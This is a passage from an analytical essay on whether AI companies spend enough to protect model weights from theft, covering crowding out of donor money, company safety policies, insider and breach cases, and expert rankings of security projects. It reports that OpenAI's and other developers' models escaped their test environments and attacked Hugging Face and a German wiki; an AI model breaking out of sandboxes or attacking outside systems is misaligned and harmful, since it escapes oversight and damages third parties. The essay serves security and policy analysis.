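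A six-month lead over free models can also matter a great deal. Defenders can use that time to repair the vulnerabilities that a new model finds, but a thief with the same model could attack before they finish. Some harms would also be permanent. If a stolen model helped someone start a pandemic, the deaths could not be undone, even if a free model could have given the same help six months later.

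The argument works best for a single theft, because a state that steals one model in January has no advantage left by July. But a state with a spy in place can copy each new model as it appears and keep its advantage over users of open models indefinitely.

Better security might also lengthen the lag between American models and open ones. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that China's shortage of computing power should put it about 13 months behind, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. If American companies stopped distillation and theft, open models might arrive several months later. A donor who treats today's lag as fixed would then underestimate what security can achieve. But if open models keep pace because their developers are ingenious, protecting American weights will do little to delay them, and the sceptics' reply is much stronger.

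### Thieves need computing power

A stolen model is useless without chips to run it on. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could make weights less worth stealing. Developers had begun to improve their models' answers by letting them compute for longer on each question, which makes each use more expensive for a thief as well as for the developer. Ord expects that anyone using a stolen model on the scale of a leading company would spend much more on running it than they had saved on training. If each answer takes a hundred times as much computing, chips that could have run a million copies of the model can run only ten thousand.

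Ord was exploring what would follow if the training of ever larger models stalled, and he was unsure that it would. That training has not stopped, since Anthropic planned to start pre-training another model in January 2027. Ord also considers that developers might use the extra computing to create better training material. The finished weights would then contain more of the ability, and a thief would get it without paying for it.

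How much a shortage of chips protects outsiders depends on what the thief wants to do. Someone with $10 million can carry out 100,000 tasks at $100 each but only 1,000 at $10,000 each. The higher cost per task would ruin a plan to sell the model to the public or run a huge automated research programme, but it would hardly hinder someone who needs good answers to a few hundred questions about a weapon. Ord observes that users can concentrate computing on a few hard problems in this way.

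High running costs protect the company's sales more than they protect the public. A competitor with a stolen copy would have nearly the same running costs as the company and could not undercut it by much, so the company would lose less from the theft. These costs do less to reduce the harm from a small number of very dangerous uses. If Ord is right, high running costs reduce the total loss from theft, but they may also weaken the company's reason to prevent it.

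States are better placed than criminals to use a stolen model. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at about 16 times China's, so China could not run a stolen model as widely as its developer does, but it has enough for important government work. Chinese companies can also work around the shortage by renting American chips in other countries, which export controls do not prevent. In 2025 four engineers from Beijing flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. An embargoed state without China's industry or money would find all this much harder.

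### A catastrophe would hurt the company too

Sceptics can also point out that a pandemic or a collapse of the power grid would harm an AI company's employees and ruin the company along with its customers. If people traced the disaster to a model stolen from the company, it would probably not survive. A rich company therefore has a strong financial reason to prevent such a disaster. If its owners have $1.5 trillion to lose, a measure that lowers the chance of ruin by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1.5 billion to them.

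But this stake has the same limit as liability, because the owners can lose no more than the company is worth. If a catastrophe did a hundred times that much harm, the same measure would be worth $150 billion to everyone combined and still only $1.5 billion to the owners. Employees and directors also fear for their own lives and families, which may influence them more than the share price does. But they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk, and they may doubt that their own restraint would help if thieves can get a similar model elsewhere.

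How far the company's interest falls short therefore depends on the chance and size of a catastrophe. Let L be the company's private loss from a theft, H the ordinary harm to outsiders, C the harm to outsiders from a catastrophe, and p the chance that the theft causes one that would not have happened otherwise. Then

total loss ÷ private loss = (L + H + p × C) ÷ L

The value of p should already account for open models and for thieves' lack of chips, since both reduce the risk a theft adds. If the company's private loss is $10 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would represent an equal expected loss. This calculation is only illustrative, and nobody has good evidence for either the chance or the cost of such a catastrophe. Gopal and colleagues' experiment showed that removing a model's safeguards costs little, but it did not show how often anyone would then cause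 a disaster.

People who think p is practically zero must base any case for outside money on hacking, the national lead and the race between developers, and the company's own loss may be a fair share of the total harm from these. The total harm is much larger than the company's loss, even at a company worth $1.5 trillion, for people who think a theft could plausibly kill millions.

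## What companies have promised and done

Nobody can measure the losses directly, but the companies' conduct offers some evidence on this dispute. If the strong form of the sceptics' case is right, AI companies can be expected to name states among the attackers they plan to stop, build defences before the models that need them exist, and keep investing when nothing has gone wrong. If the critics are right, the companies can be expected to plan only for criminals and competitors, leave themselves room to do less when rivals do less, and increase spending sharply after incidents that outsiders can see.

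A growing security team is consistent with both predictions, because a company whose revenue is growing quickly hires more people of every kind. Better evidence is which attackers a company leaves out of its security plans and when it makes its largest security efforts.

### Promises and exit clauses

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it will need. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July 2026. AI Lab Watch compared all three companies' policies as they stood in mid-2025, so the table describes OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies at that date, and their terms may have changed since.

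| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (mid-2025) | Google DeepMind (mid-2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | A standard called ASL-3, meant to stop most attackers | A "High" standard, which AI Lab Watch likens to SL2 or slightly better, and a "Critical" one still to be written | Between SL2 and about SL4, depending on the model's abilities |
| Attackers left out | States that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and many insiders | Not stated | Not stated, apart from the reference to RAND's levels |
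| Dependence on rivals | Minimum plans apply whatever rivals do; stricter protection depends on them | May do less if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May do less if other developers don't adopt similar protection |

ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards numbered differently from RAND's security levels. It covers attacks by criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, so it is fairly close to the ordinary security that both sides expect companies to buy.

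Google DeepMind named the highest level of the three. It recommended roughly SL4 for models that carry out AI research with almost no human involvement, and roughly SL3 for slightly less capable models. But it repeatedly called these levels recommendations, gave no details of how it would reach them, and said that its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

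OpenAI's standard listed sensible themes but not the attackers it was meant to stop, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company met it. OpenAI's exit clause was stricter than Google DeepMind's. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm that a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable protection, and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more careful than that rival.

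Such clauses are hard to reconcile with the strong form of premise 4. If a company's own potential losses were reason enough to buy all the protection needed against states, it would have much less reason to make that protection depend on what its rivals do. The clauses don't prove bad faith, though, because going first can put a company at a disadvantage.

### The exception for insiders

Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 security standard to its models in May 2025 and narrowed the standard the same month. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, while the new text excludes all insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised. AI Lab Watch reports that the exception covers people who can request access to systems that process the weights, which probably includes many employees. The site presumes that Anthropic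 had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version.

Anthropic gave a different reason in its policy's changelog. ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks theft is less likely to lead to this than a universal jailbreak, which is a trick that reliably gets past a model's refusals. It adds that the relatively small number of employees who could steal a model doesn't significantly affect the risk.

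The comparison with jailbreaks is plausible, but it is a weak reason to leave insiders out. A company can often fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, but an employee who posted the weights online would give everyone permanent access to a model without safeguards.

A small number of employees can also pose a large risk. Suppose that 200 people could copy the weights, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of doing so for a spy. The chance that at least one does is 18% a year. If the company cut the number to 20, the chance would fall to 2%. AI Lab Watch adds that an outsider who hacks an employee's computer gains that employee's access. Giving many employees access therefore also makes the company more vulnerable to outsiders.

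The exception for insiders matters to the funding dispute because intelligence services recruit them. ASL-3 also excludes states that target the company, so it leaves out most of the threat that donors worry about.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy also promised a stricter standard, ASL-4, that "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", though Anthropic had not yet specified what the standard would involve. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

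Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ most for the most dangerous models. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security at around SL4. It plans to give its own model protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. If a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, the company again recommends about SL4 for the industry, along with controls on even the most trusted insiders, including the chief executive. For that case, Anthropic itself plans measures including research on new defences and intensive monitoring of its AI development, but it does not commit to a particular security level.

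In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said that it had been able to apply ASL-3 on its own "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It said that stricter protection might be impossible without collective action, citing RAND on the difficulty of SL5. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic's admission that it can't promise the protection it recommends is unusually direct evidence against the strong form of the objection, because Anthropic is one of the richest developers. The company has an interest in saying this, because competition is a convenient excuse for lower standards. But its reasoning closely matches the economic argument. It warns that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

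Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" on releasing models. An Anthropic employee, giving a personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. The 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The rewrite changed the default, so that Anthropic no longer has to invoke an exception to do less than its strictest standard and must do more than its basic plan only if certain conditions hold.

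The first condition is that Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model able to automate its research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay development until it can strongly argue that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If the lead lasted six months, Anthropic could install a security measure that takes four months, but not one that takes two years, because the duty to delay would end when the lead did. Gekker and colleagues expect SL5 to take five or more years, which is far longer than the delay this clause can provide.

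The second condition is strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model has contained the risk. If it has that evidence, Anthropic must match their protection, delaying its work if necessary. This could prevent a race in which each company waits for the others to act first, but AI Lab Watch points out that companies can't easily prove their security to each other even when they want to. Anthropic may therefore seldom have the evidence this condition requires.

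Neither clause prevents Anthropic from doing more than it promised. The policy says Anthropic would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, and the company delayed training in late 2026 to protect its weights better. But an outside funder can't count on voluntary restraint the way it could count on a binding rule.

AI Lab Watch asked companies to publish what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fell short of it. Anthropic now does much of this. Every three to six months it publishes a report on its models' risks and discusses there whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. But it recommends only SL4, and AI Lab Watch thinks that companies need SL5 once AI makes their staff about ten times faster, and that most of the benefit of security comes only at that level.

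### Work on defence against states

Anthropic has also started work on stronger protection. The rewritten policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals with deadlines, and Anthropic publicly grades itself on those goals. Its main security goal is to harden its internal systems against theft and tampering by 1 July 2027. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, so some weaknesses could remain even if it meets the goal.

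Anthropic thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for hardening its systems could fall several months after such a model exists. The strong form of the sceptics' view predicts the opposite, though the forecast could be too early or Anthropic could finish ahead of schedule.

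A second set of projects, which Anthropic calls "moonshot" research, is meant to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers. In one, staff tested how the company's research would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and very limited remote access. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, records that the first phase was due in May 2026. Anthropic postponed it to the end of September to speed up the general hardening. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. Full isolation of weights that aren't in use is one of RAND's measures for SL5.

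By October, Anthropic had run some of its work in prototype environments to find out how much productivity it would lose. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun installing them in its real systems, but had not tested the physical security that would have to accompany them. Another prototype checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights, which would help Anthropic notice if an intruder had swapped or altered its model.

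A company that cared only about criminals and competitors would have little reason to do this work, so the work is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' prediction. The postponement is harder to interpret. Basic hardening helps against every attacker, including states, and might have been the best use of the same engineers even if the company had considered everyone's losses, not only its own. But a company with a weak incentive to stop spies would have made the same choice.

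### Before and after the summer of 2026

The companies were investing in security long before the incidents of 2026. In early 2024, Jeffrey Ladish described how Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people, and the company was already planning to double it. That October, Anthropic published the controls it intended to use for ASL-3 and said that many were already in place. The controls included requiring several people to approve any use of the weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeping its offices for hidden listening devices.

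OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Its members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Dane Stuckey joined the company as chief information security officer in October. Google had already invested in counter-espionage for years, according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advised some smaller developers, told Axios that such companies "just haven't thought about it at all".

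No known theft of weights prompted these efforts, which supports the sceptics, at least on ordinary corporate security. OpenAI's steps in 2024 followed a breach in 2023, but nobody has shown that the breach caused them.

The largest reported effort came later, after OpenAI's own AI systems had caused harm. In the months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees say that the company added no further security measures, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The models then escaped from their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

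In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security on the orders of Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, according to one unnamed person cited in a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. By then OpenAI had found more cases of its agents getting out of their test environments, and Anthropic had reported similar breaches by its own models, according to Calcalist. In November, also after these incidents, Anthropic announced the transfer of more than 100 additional employees to safety and security.

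A sceptic can reply that incentives worked here as they should, since managers who had underestimated a risk spent more after an incident showed their mistake. Some of that spending also protects model weights, because a company needs tight access controls and good records to stop both a spy and a misbehaving AI agent. Anthropic's planned monitoring of its internal AI development is explicitly meant to catch both.

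But managers learn this way only from harm they notice. Hugging Face was an outside victim, and the attack led to scrutiny by local, state and federal officials, including the White House. An undetected theft brings no such scrutiny, so companies that raise their spending mainly after public incidents will respond more slowly to espionage than to accidents.

The agents' attack may not have been OpenAI's only reason to act in August. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI also broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some of the company's internal systems. No one has reported that they stole anything for a competitor or a state, but their break-in showed that a real thief might succeed.

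### Breaches and insiders

The publicly known cases at the three companies involve code, documents and conversations, with no confirmed loss of weights.

| Case | Who gained access | What they reached | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | An outside hacker | Internal messages with details of GPT-4 | A newspaper report in July 2024 |
| Google, before March 2024 | An employee, since convicted | More than 1,000 confidential documents | His arrest |
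| OpenAI, July 2026 | Three security researchers | Employees' accounts and a large store of code | Their own firm |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | An engineer, according to unproven charges | A room used for confidential meetings | OpenAI and prosecutors |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | A security start-up | Internal chat channels | The start-up itself |

OpenAI told its staff about the first breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, who learned of it from The New York Times some 15 months later (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI has since said the hacker saw only chat channels open to the whole company. That makes the breach less serious in one way, but it also means details of OpenAI's most valuable model were in channels every employee could read.

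OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner had already warned in an internal memo, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", that China could infiltrate the company. He shared the memo with some board members after the breach. OpenAI fired him in 2024. Fortune reports that the company denied the firing was connected to the memo, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking information.

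In the best-documented case, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two companies in China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). They later added economic espionage charges, which each carry up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for trade-secret theft. The department quoted his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he said his product would help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure.

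The Cipher Brief reports that Ding uploaded more than a thousand documents about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account, and calls his conviction the first in the United States for AI-specific economic espionage. Google had much more money and more counter-espionage experience than a young AI company, so the case suggests that those advantages don't reliably stop an insider. The case is weaker evidence about the security of Google's model weights, which need different protection from documents that engineers use every day.

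The recorder found at OpenAI involves a kind of insider that ASL-3 and the weak form of the sceptics' view both cover only partly. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined the company in July 2025, plugged the encrypted device into a conference room television and hid it in toilet paper. Qazinform's *OpenAI engineer charged over hidden recorder* reports that he had no authorised access to the room and that security staff later found a similar device in his unattended bag. He is presumed innocent and faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

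OpenAI says that its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job". Staff found the recording device and the company publicised the case, but the discovery doesn't show how long the device had been there or how many others like it would go unnoticed. Prosecutors also say that Alfozan used an AI tool for employees to look up internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Guarding a conference room is of limited use if any employee can find similar information with a search tool.

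### What staff warned about

The five people who told Reuters about OpenAI's weaknesses said the company stored most of its code in one repository. Anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred spies, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, two widely used services for sharing code and messages.

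This is almost the opposite of compartmentalisation, the main remedy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose for algorithmic secrets. Some staff thought foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Three of the people added that the company had not regularly reviewed its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often changed these tools for their own work, and no one consistently checked whether the changes had made the tools less secure.

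OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls and that the main repository doesn't contain model weights. It has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. After Reuters asked for comment, it announced another "internal security sprint".

The July intrusion supports the staff on one important point, because it suggests that OpenAI's code was not safe even from a small, skilled team. Hacktron's three researchers, who had far fewer resources than an intelligence service, reached the repository with the help of a commercial AI model made by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Outside researchers also told The New York Times that they had found ways to see internal code and messages, and that OpenAI initially disregarded them. OpenAI said it had acted immediately on such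 reports.

These cases raise doubts about the weak form of the objection as well as the strong one, because the weak form predicts that companies will buy protection against industrial spies and criminal gangs, who could use similar methods. The sceptics can answer that OpenAI was growing extremely fast and is now catching up on security, or that it rationally spends less on secrets that would be expensive to guard. The evidence also concerns code and messages, and OpenAI may protect its weights much better.

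OpenAI also appears in more of these reports than its competitors, but that doesn't prove that it is the least secure. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that OpenAI had "very bad security", but that other AI companies were not much better. In late October the start-up Cathedral Systems said that it had gained access to Anthropic's internal chat channels, where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the intruders had obtained some business contact details and basic user records. Its statement, as Reuters reported it, did not make clear how much the intruders had learned about Anthropic's models.

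### No confirmed theft of closed weights

By December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed model's weights, which the developer keeps private, and the cases that came to light in 2026 don't change this. The leaks at Meta and Mistral that RAND cited show that weights can get out, but they became known because copies circulated. Sceptics can fairly say that, despite years of intense interest in frontier models, nobody has proven a theft of their most valuable component.

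How much this shows depends on the thief. A thief who wants to sell a stolen model or give it away has to let other people use it, and customers or researchers would probably recognise it. An intelligence service can use its copy in secret. Suppose that before looking at the record, an observer gives each kind of thief a 50% chance of having succeeded in recent years.

- If 90% of thefts by people who sell or publish models become known, the absence of any known case should lower the observer's estimate for such thieves to 9%.
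- If companies notice a quarter of thefts by spies, and 40% of those become public, then only 10% become known. The absence of any known case should lower the estimate for spies only to 47%.

The percentages are invented, but the two cases would differ under any plausible numbers. The public record is good evidence that companies have kept their weights from thieves who would show off or sell a copy, but it provides very little evidence about whether they have kept them from spies.

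The way companies disclose incidents makes their silence even less informative. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI employees had known for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. In contrast, OpenAI itself announced a breach at one of its suppliers that involved information about OpenAI's users (*What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, 2025). One plausible explanation is that companies disclose a breach more readily when it affects customers, who will have to be told anyway. A theft of model weights need not involve any customer data, so companies may be less likely to disclose one.

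None of this is evidence that states have stolen closed weights, and an argument that treats every silence as a hidden theft could never be proved wrong. Ladish suspected such thefts in 2024 because of states' general abilities, not a known case. At least some Chinese developers seem to have lacked the weights of the best American models, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would have had much less need to put millions of questions to Claude if they could have run it themselves. An intelligence service could still have stolen a model and kept it for its own use.

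Mandatory incident reporting could make the record more useful, but it can't reveal thefts that companies never detect. To account for those, outsiders would have to test companies' defences directly, as Hacktron and Cathedral did without being asked. The results would be better evidence of security than another year without reported incidents.

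## What outside money can add

Even if AI companies buy too little protection against theft, a donor may not be able to supply the rest. Premise 5, that an outside funder adds little at these companies, could be true even if premise 4 is false. A company can cut its own security budget when someone else starts paying. A donor therefore needs to know how much total security spending will rise, which may be much less than the donation.

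### When a gift replaces the company's own money

In the earlier worked example, which uses Gordon and Loeb's model, a company faces a 20% chance of a theft that would cost it $10 billion and everyone together $100 billion. It spends $347 million on security, which leaves a 4.5% chance of theft. Suppose a donor now provides $100 million of exactly the same kind of protection. If g is the gift, the company stops spending when

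a(z + g) + 1 = √(avL)

The gift doesn't change the right-hand side, so the company cuts its own spending, z, by the full amount of g. It now spends $247 million, total protection stays at $347 million, and the chance of theft remains 4.5%. In effect, the donor has given $100 million to the company's shareholders. Economists call this crowding out. Before the gift, another dollar of protection would have saved everyone combined $10, but only if the company didn't cut its own budget in response.

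A very large gift would improve security. If the donor gave $500 million, the company would spend nothing of its own, and the chance of theft would fall to 3.3%. The expected total loss would fall by $1.14 billion. That is only $2.28 per dollar given, because the first $347 million would only replace money the company would have spent anyway.

The donor could do better by offering to pay half the cost of any protection the company buys. The company would then buy $532 million of protection, and the chance of theft would fall to 3.2%. The donor's $266 million would reduce the expected total loss by $1.31 billion, or almost $5 for each dollar the donor spends. But the company could relabel ordinary costs as security to collect more, and the donor would be subsidising a business that might be worth more than a trillion dollars.

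Real managers may not adjust as precisely as the model assumes. If the company cut its budget by only $60 million after the $100 million gift, the other $40 million would pay for new protection and reduce the expected total loss by about $367 million. Nobody knows how far AI companies would cut back, so a donor who funds something they already buy can't be sure how much protection the gift will add.

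### Gifts that change what the company buys

Suppose the donor instead funds research that doubles the effect of every dollar spent on protection. If the company kept its budget at $347 million, the chance of theft would fall to 2.5%. But the company now needs less money to reach its stopping point, so it cuts its budget to $266 million. This crowding out cancels about a third of the gain, and the chance of theft falls only to 3.2%.

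A donor could also fund work towards a liability law. If the law made the company pay $10 billion of outsiders' losses, its private loss would double to $20 billion. The chance of theft would again fall to 3.2%, because doubling L has the same effect on the stopping condition as doubling a. This time the company would raise its budget to $532 million.

| | No gift | $100 million of ordinary protection | Research doubles the effect of spending | Law doubles the private loss |
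|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's spending | $347 million | $247 million | $266 million | $532 million |
| Chance of theft | 4.5% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Expected total loss | $4.47 billion | $4.47 billion | $3.16 billion | $3.16 billion |
| Company's spending plus its expected loss | $794 million | $694 million | $582 million | $1.16 billion |

The last row suggests that the company should welcome the research results, since the research leaves it $212 million better off. It has a reason to lobby against the law, which leaves it $370 million worse off, so the donor has to allow for the campaign failing. If the law passed, it would cut the expected total loss by about $1.1 billion more than it added to the company's spending. A $10 million campaign would therefore need a little under a 1% chance of success to break even.

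Whether research needs a donor depends partly on how its cost compares with the company's $212 million gain. If the research cost $150 million, the company would profit by paying for it alone, and a donation could again crowd out the company's money. If it cost $300 million, no single company would pay, even though applying the research at just one company would save everyone combined almost $1.4 billion. Two companies could split the cost and both profit, but each would prefer the other to pay.

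Research can even increase a company's spending on a defence if the company currently spends nothing on it. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of stealing the model, and the first dollar of defence against it would save the company only 80 cents, so the company spends nothing. If research doubles the effect of each dollar, the first dollar saves $1.60. The company then spends $331 million, and the chance of theft falls to 15.8%. Donors have the most reason to look for defences like this, because their money wouldn't replace any of the company's own spending.

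### How many people already work on these problems

In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving estimated how many people work on the security problems she thinks deserve more attention. She listed organisations and guessed how many people at each contributed to relevant projects.

| Problem | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Preventing theft of weights and algorithms | 30–40 |
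| Preventing sabotage of models during development | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use powerful models, and for what | 2–10 |
| Verifying what data centres are computing | 20–30 |
| Using AI systems as workers without having to trust them | 5–15 |
| Detecting and stopping AI systems that run without permission | 1–5 |

She puts the total at about 120 people. Many of them divide their time between projects, so she thinks they do the work of only 40 to 60 full-time employees. For comparison, she estimates that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure such as power grids, which she considers important but relatively well funded.

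Chaver calls her investigation "relatively shallow" and says it probably missed independent and unpublished research. She gives her own opinion rather than her employer's, but her employer funds this field and she was inviting grant applications. She also counted only people who had significantly advanced these fields with existential risk in mind. That presumably leaves out most of the staff who run an AI company's ordinary security, so a sceptic could say the count misses most of the relevant work.

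The count is more useful for defences that companies don't buy. If each full-time worker costs $300,000 a year, the shortlist costs $12 million to $18 million a year, and a single large donor could afford to double it. But the donor would first have to find another 40 to 60 suitable people, and Chaver thinks a shortage of experienced people limits progress most.

### What a donor could pay for

Security staff at a large AI company are the clearest case for premise 5. The company already pays them, benefits directly from their work and can afford to hire more, so a donation towards their salaries would probably replace the company's own money. Similarly, an engineer who takes one of these jobs adds little if the next candidate was just as good. But if the post would otherwise have stayed empty for a year, a scarce specialist could do a lot of good in it, even though a donor has no reason to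 fund it. Chaver considers these jobs the most direct way to work on the problem, although they tend to involve urgent, short-term tasks.

Outside money has a better chance of adding something when it funds shared research on hardware and secure designs. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to fund this research. He compares it to countries with advanced nuclear safeguards helping others secure their weapons, since almost nobody benefits from a stolen bomb. He thinks free designs would help smaller developers most, and suggests worked examples for common combinations of models and chips. Each company has its own systems, so engineers would have to adapt the designs before using them.

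Chaver finds that organisations such as RAND can describe what a company needs, but often no organisation outside the companies exists to build it. She suggests nonprofit research groups, consultancies that build prototypes to order, and start-ups to fill this gap. Such a group needs engineers who know how AI companies work, because the companies are unlikely to adopt a tool that doesn't fit their systems. It also needs people who can attack the tool the way a state would.

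Private investors may already be willing to fund the start-ups. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* reports that founders and investors at a San Francisco event in October 2026 expected light regulation to bring higher profits for companies building AI-powered defence and security systems. A donor who backs a product that AI companies want to buy this year may only be replacing a venture capitalist. 80,000 Hours lists several funders, including Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures, that focus on the less commercial problems. Chaver warns that the security customers currently demand can fall far short of SL5. She favours start-ups when a partial improvement is useful and selling it now would make the eventual solution cheaper or better.

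Everyone can use a good security standard once someone has written it, so each company would rather let others do the work. RAND's security levels show that an outside group can fill this gap. Chaver says the industry adopted RAND's report as a voluntary standard, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to it in their safety policies. But meeting a standard costs much more than referring to it, and those policies leave the companies room to do less.

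Companies already pay for some independent testing. After models from several companies broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, The Next Web reported that three of the companies had used the same testing firm, Irregular. Its test environments had stayed connected to the public internet while the models' safeguards were deliberately off. Irregular told Reuters that the incidents at Meta and Anthropic resulted from a misconfigured environment, not from models escaping a sealed one. Testing can itself cause harm, and when several companies rely on one supplier, the same mistake can affect them all.

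A tester paid by a donor would depend less on the company's goodwill and could insist on publishing the results. But it would still need the company's permission to test thoroughly, and it couldn't fully imitate an intelligence service. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), from the think tank IFP, proposes quarterly tests by American intelligence and military agencies, which would use secret software flaws and physical break-ins that commercial testers can't replicate. Donors could fund tests against the kinds of attackers SL3 covers, but only a government could run the tests that matter most for SL5.

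Companies may underinvest in training because an engineer can take the new skills to a rival. 80,000 Hours says that it is much easier for a security professional to learn about AI than for an AI specialist to learn security, and that the field has far more junior than senior people. It reports shortages in infrastructure security, hardware and verification. A grant that helps an experienced security engineer move into AI security is therefore likely to achieve more than another beginners' course. Companies can benefit by hiring these engineers, without having to adopt a new tool. But because companies pay well, they may also hire away people whom a donor trained to work at nonprofits or in government.

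Lawmakers also need evidence, and without outside groups their main source is often the companies, which have an interest in the outcome. Chaver cites as a success the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that promoted verifying the location of AI chips. The idea later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia then developed it as a feature. This suggests that an outside group can influence a large company through government, but it doesn't show what Nvidia would have done without the group's work.

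### An expert ranking of projects

Gekker and colleagues asked experts which AI security projects would achieve the most for the effort involved. Fourteen people at a workshop rated the projects' importance, seven others estimated the effort, and two researchers counted the organisations already making a serious attempt. The authors then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)]

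Adding one to the number of existing efforts counts the new project, so it and each existing effort get an equal share of the credit. The table shows some results.

| Project | Cost-effectiveness | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Free collection of security guidance and training material | 2.29 | 8.75 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 1.74 | 36.83 |
| Specifications for top-tier security testing | 1.27 | 18.00 |
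| Technical security standards | 0.54 | 32.50 |
| Government background checks for sensitive staff | 0.48 | 24.20 |
| Public-private partnerships for large security investments | 0.17 | 38.50 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for storing and using weights | 0.03 | 35.54 |
| Confidential computing | 0.02 | 42.73 |

Confidential computing scored almost five times as high as the collection of guidance on importance, but only about a hundredth as high on cost-effectiveness. Either the experts thought confidential computing would take far more effort, or the researchers found many more groups already working on it, or both. "Effort" includes difficulty and coordination as well as money, so the scores don't measure how much good a dollar would do.

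The scores are also sensitive to individual opinions. Experts rated importance from 1 to 5, and Gekker and colleagues converted a 4 to 10 points and a 5 to 100. If ten experts all gave a project a 4, its average would be 10, but if one changed to a 5, it would rise to 19. The authors acknowledge that their conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that they probably missed unpublished work at companies and in government.

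That omission matters for premise 5. The formula reduces a project's score if other groups are visibly working on it, but not if a company would start the same work next year or would cut its budget after a donation. A project can therefore score well even if a donation would mostly replace someone else's money. Large projects could instead score too low. Confidential computing might get a very low score because it is expensive, even if a small grant could pay for a test that no chip maker wants to run.

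Some of the authors could also profit from the ranking. Irregular sells auditing and red-teaming, which rank second and third in the table, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses that another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. A project to manage the risks of such agents scored 0.84, just below the top of the ranking. The invited experts supplied the scores for importance and effort, so the authors' interests don't show that the ranking is wrong. But a funder would want a second opinion from people who wouldn't profit from it before paying for audits based on this ranking.

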